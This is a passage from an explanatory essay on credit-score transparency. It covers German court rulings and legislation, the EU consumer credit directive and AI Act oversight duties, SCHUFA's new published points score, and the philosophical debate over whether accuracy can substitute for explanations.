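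But the man has this right only if a company relied heavily on a score in deciding against him. The lower court hadn't checked this, so it has to hear the case again. The Federal Court did make such reliance easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can examine the calculation only after it has harmed them.

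A new German rule on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026, seems to go further. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) requires whoever calculates a score to tell the person, on request:

- the personal data and criteria behind the score;
- the weights of the criteria that influence it most;
- how informative the score is;
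- the scores themselves and who received them.

That wording doesn't require a refusal first. The rule also gives people the right to contest a decision that rests on the score, state their view and have a person decide. It exempts scores that meet its conditions from the EU's general ban on purely automated decisions. Courts haven't yet had time to test how the rule fits with EU law.

The EU's new consumer credit directive gives borrowers similar rights against the lender. They can ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, give their own view and request a review, according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament.

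The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating what the decision-maker sees. From December 2027, the people overseeing the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and overrule the system. The act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't specify a score, a list of factors or any other format, so a provider will need evidence that its own format lets overseers do what the act requires.

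### SCHUFA's published points

SCHUFA has replaced its main consumer scores with one that people can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, the new score runs from 100 to 999, adds up points for twelve criteria, and is the same number for the consumer and the company. The older score used about 100 criteria (Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). A customer who finds a wrong entry can now work out how many points they lost because of it, just as a doctor can work out how each risk factor affects a CHADS2 score.

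A person can contest only the score that the lender used. Hesse reports that journalists found other SCHUFA models still in use beside the published one, including a separate score for mortgages. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), companies can also get extra credit data on request, though SCHUFA rejects the charge of secrecy. When SCHUFA wrote *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that bought the old industry scores had switched to the new one. It expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026.

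Publishing the points also doesn't show that they are right. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" to "good" or lower although their finances hadn't changed. These people can now check SCHUFA's addition, but they would need to know how often people with the same points repay their debts to judge whether the drop was justified.

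### Whether accuracy can replace reasons

Some philosophers doubt that an accurate system needs explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody fully understands why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors use these drugs because studies show that they help. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it offers better explanations is choosing worse care for its patients.

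This argument is strong when everyone wants the same thing. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and a good trial can show whether the tool leads to more correct diagnoses. The argument is weaker for a loan or a prison sentence, where the person's interests may conflict with the institution's. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by planning ahead and by holding institutions to account when something goes wrong. If a credit score is right about 95 borrowers in 100, that accuracy doesn't help the other five find out which entry in their credit file to dispute.

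A supporter of accuracy can reply that a false explanation is worse than none, and that people can dispute wrong data without knowing how the model weighs them. This works for an obvious mistake in a short record, but less well for someone whose record has a hundred entries, who needs the weights to know which entries are worth correcting.

Explanations can also reveal whether an institution is following rules unrelated to accuracy. Germany's new rule forbids credit scores from using age, sex, names and addresses, although some of these may well help predict who repays. A lender could break the rule and get a more accurate score, which would look like an improvement if only accuracy were tested.
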